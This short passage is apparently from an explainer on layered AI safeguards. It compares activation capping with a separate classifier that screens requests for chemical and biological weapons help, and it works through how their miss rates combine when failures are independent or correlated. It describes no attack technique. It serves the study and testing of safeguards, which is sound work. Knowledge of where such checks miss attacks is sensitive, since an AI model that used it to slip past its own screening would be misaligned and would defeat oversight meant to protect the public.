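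In deployment, the second safeguard could be a separate model that screens requests and answers. Anthropic uses real-time classifiers and access controls for Opus 5 to prevent help with chemical and biological weapons, and these don't depend on steering. Suppose capping misses 30% of attacks and a classifier misses 10%. If their failures were unrelated, together they would miss 3%. If capping also missed every attack the classifier missed, together they would miss 10%. The developer would have to test both safeguards on the same attacks to find the combined rate.
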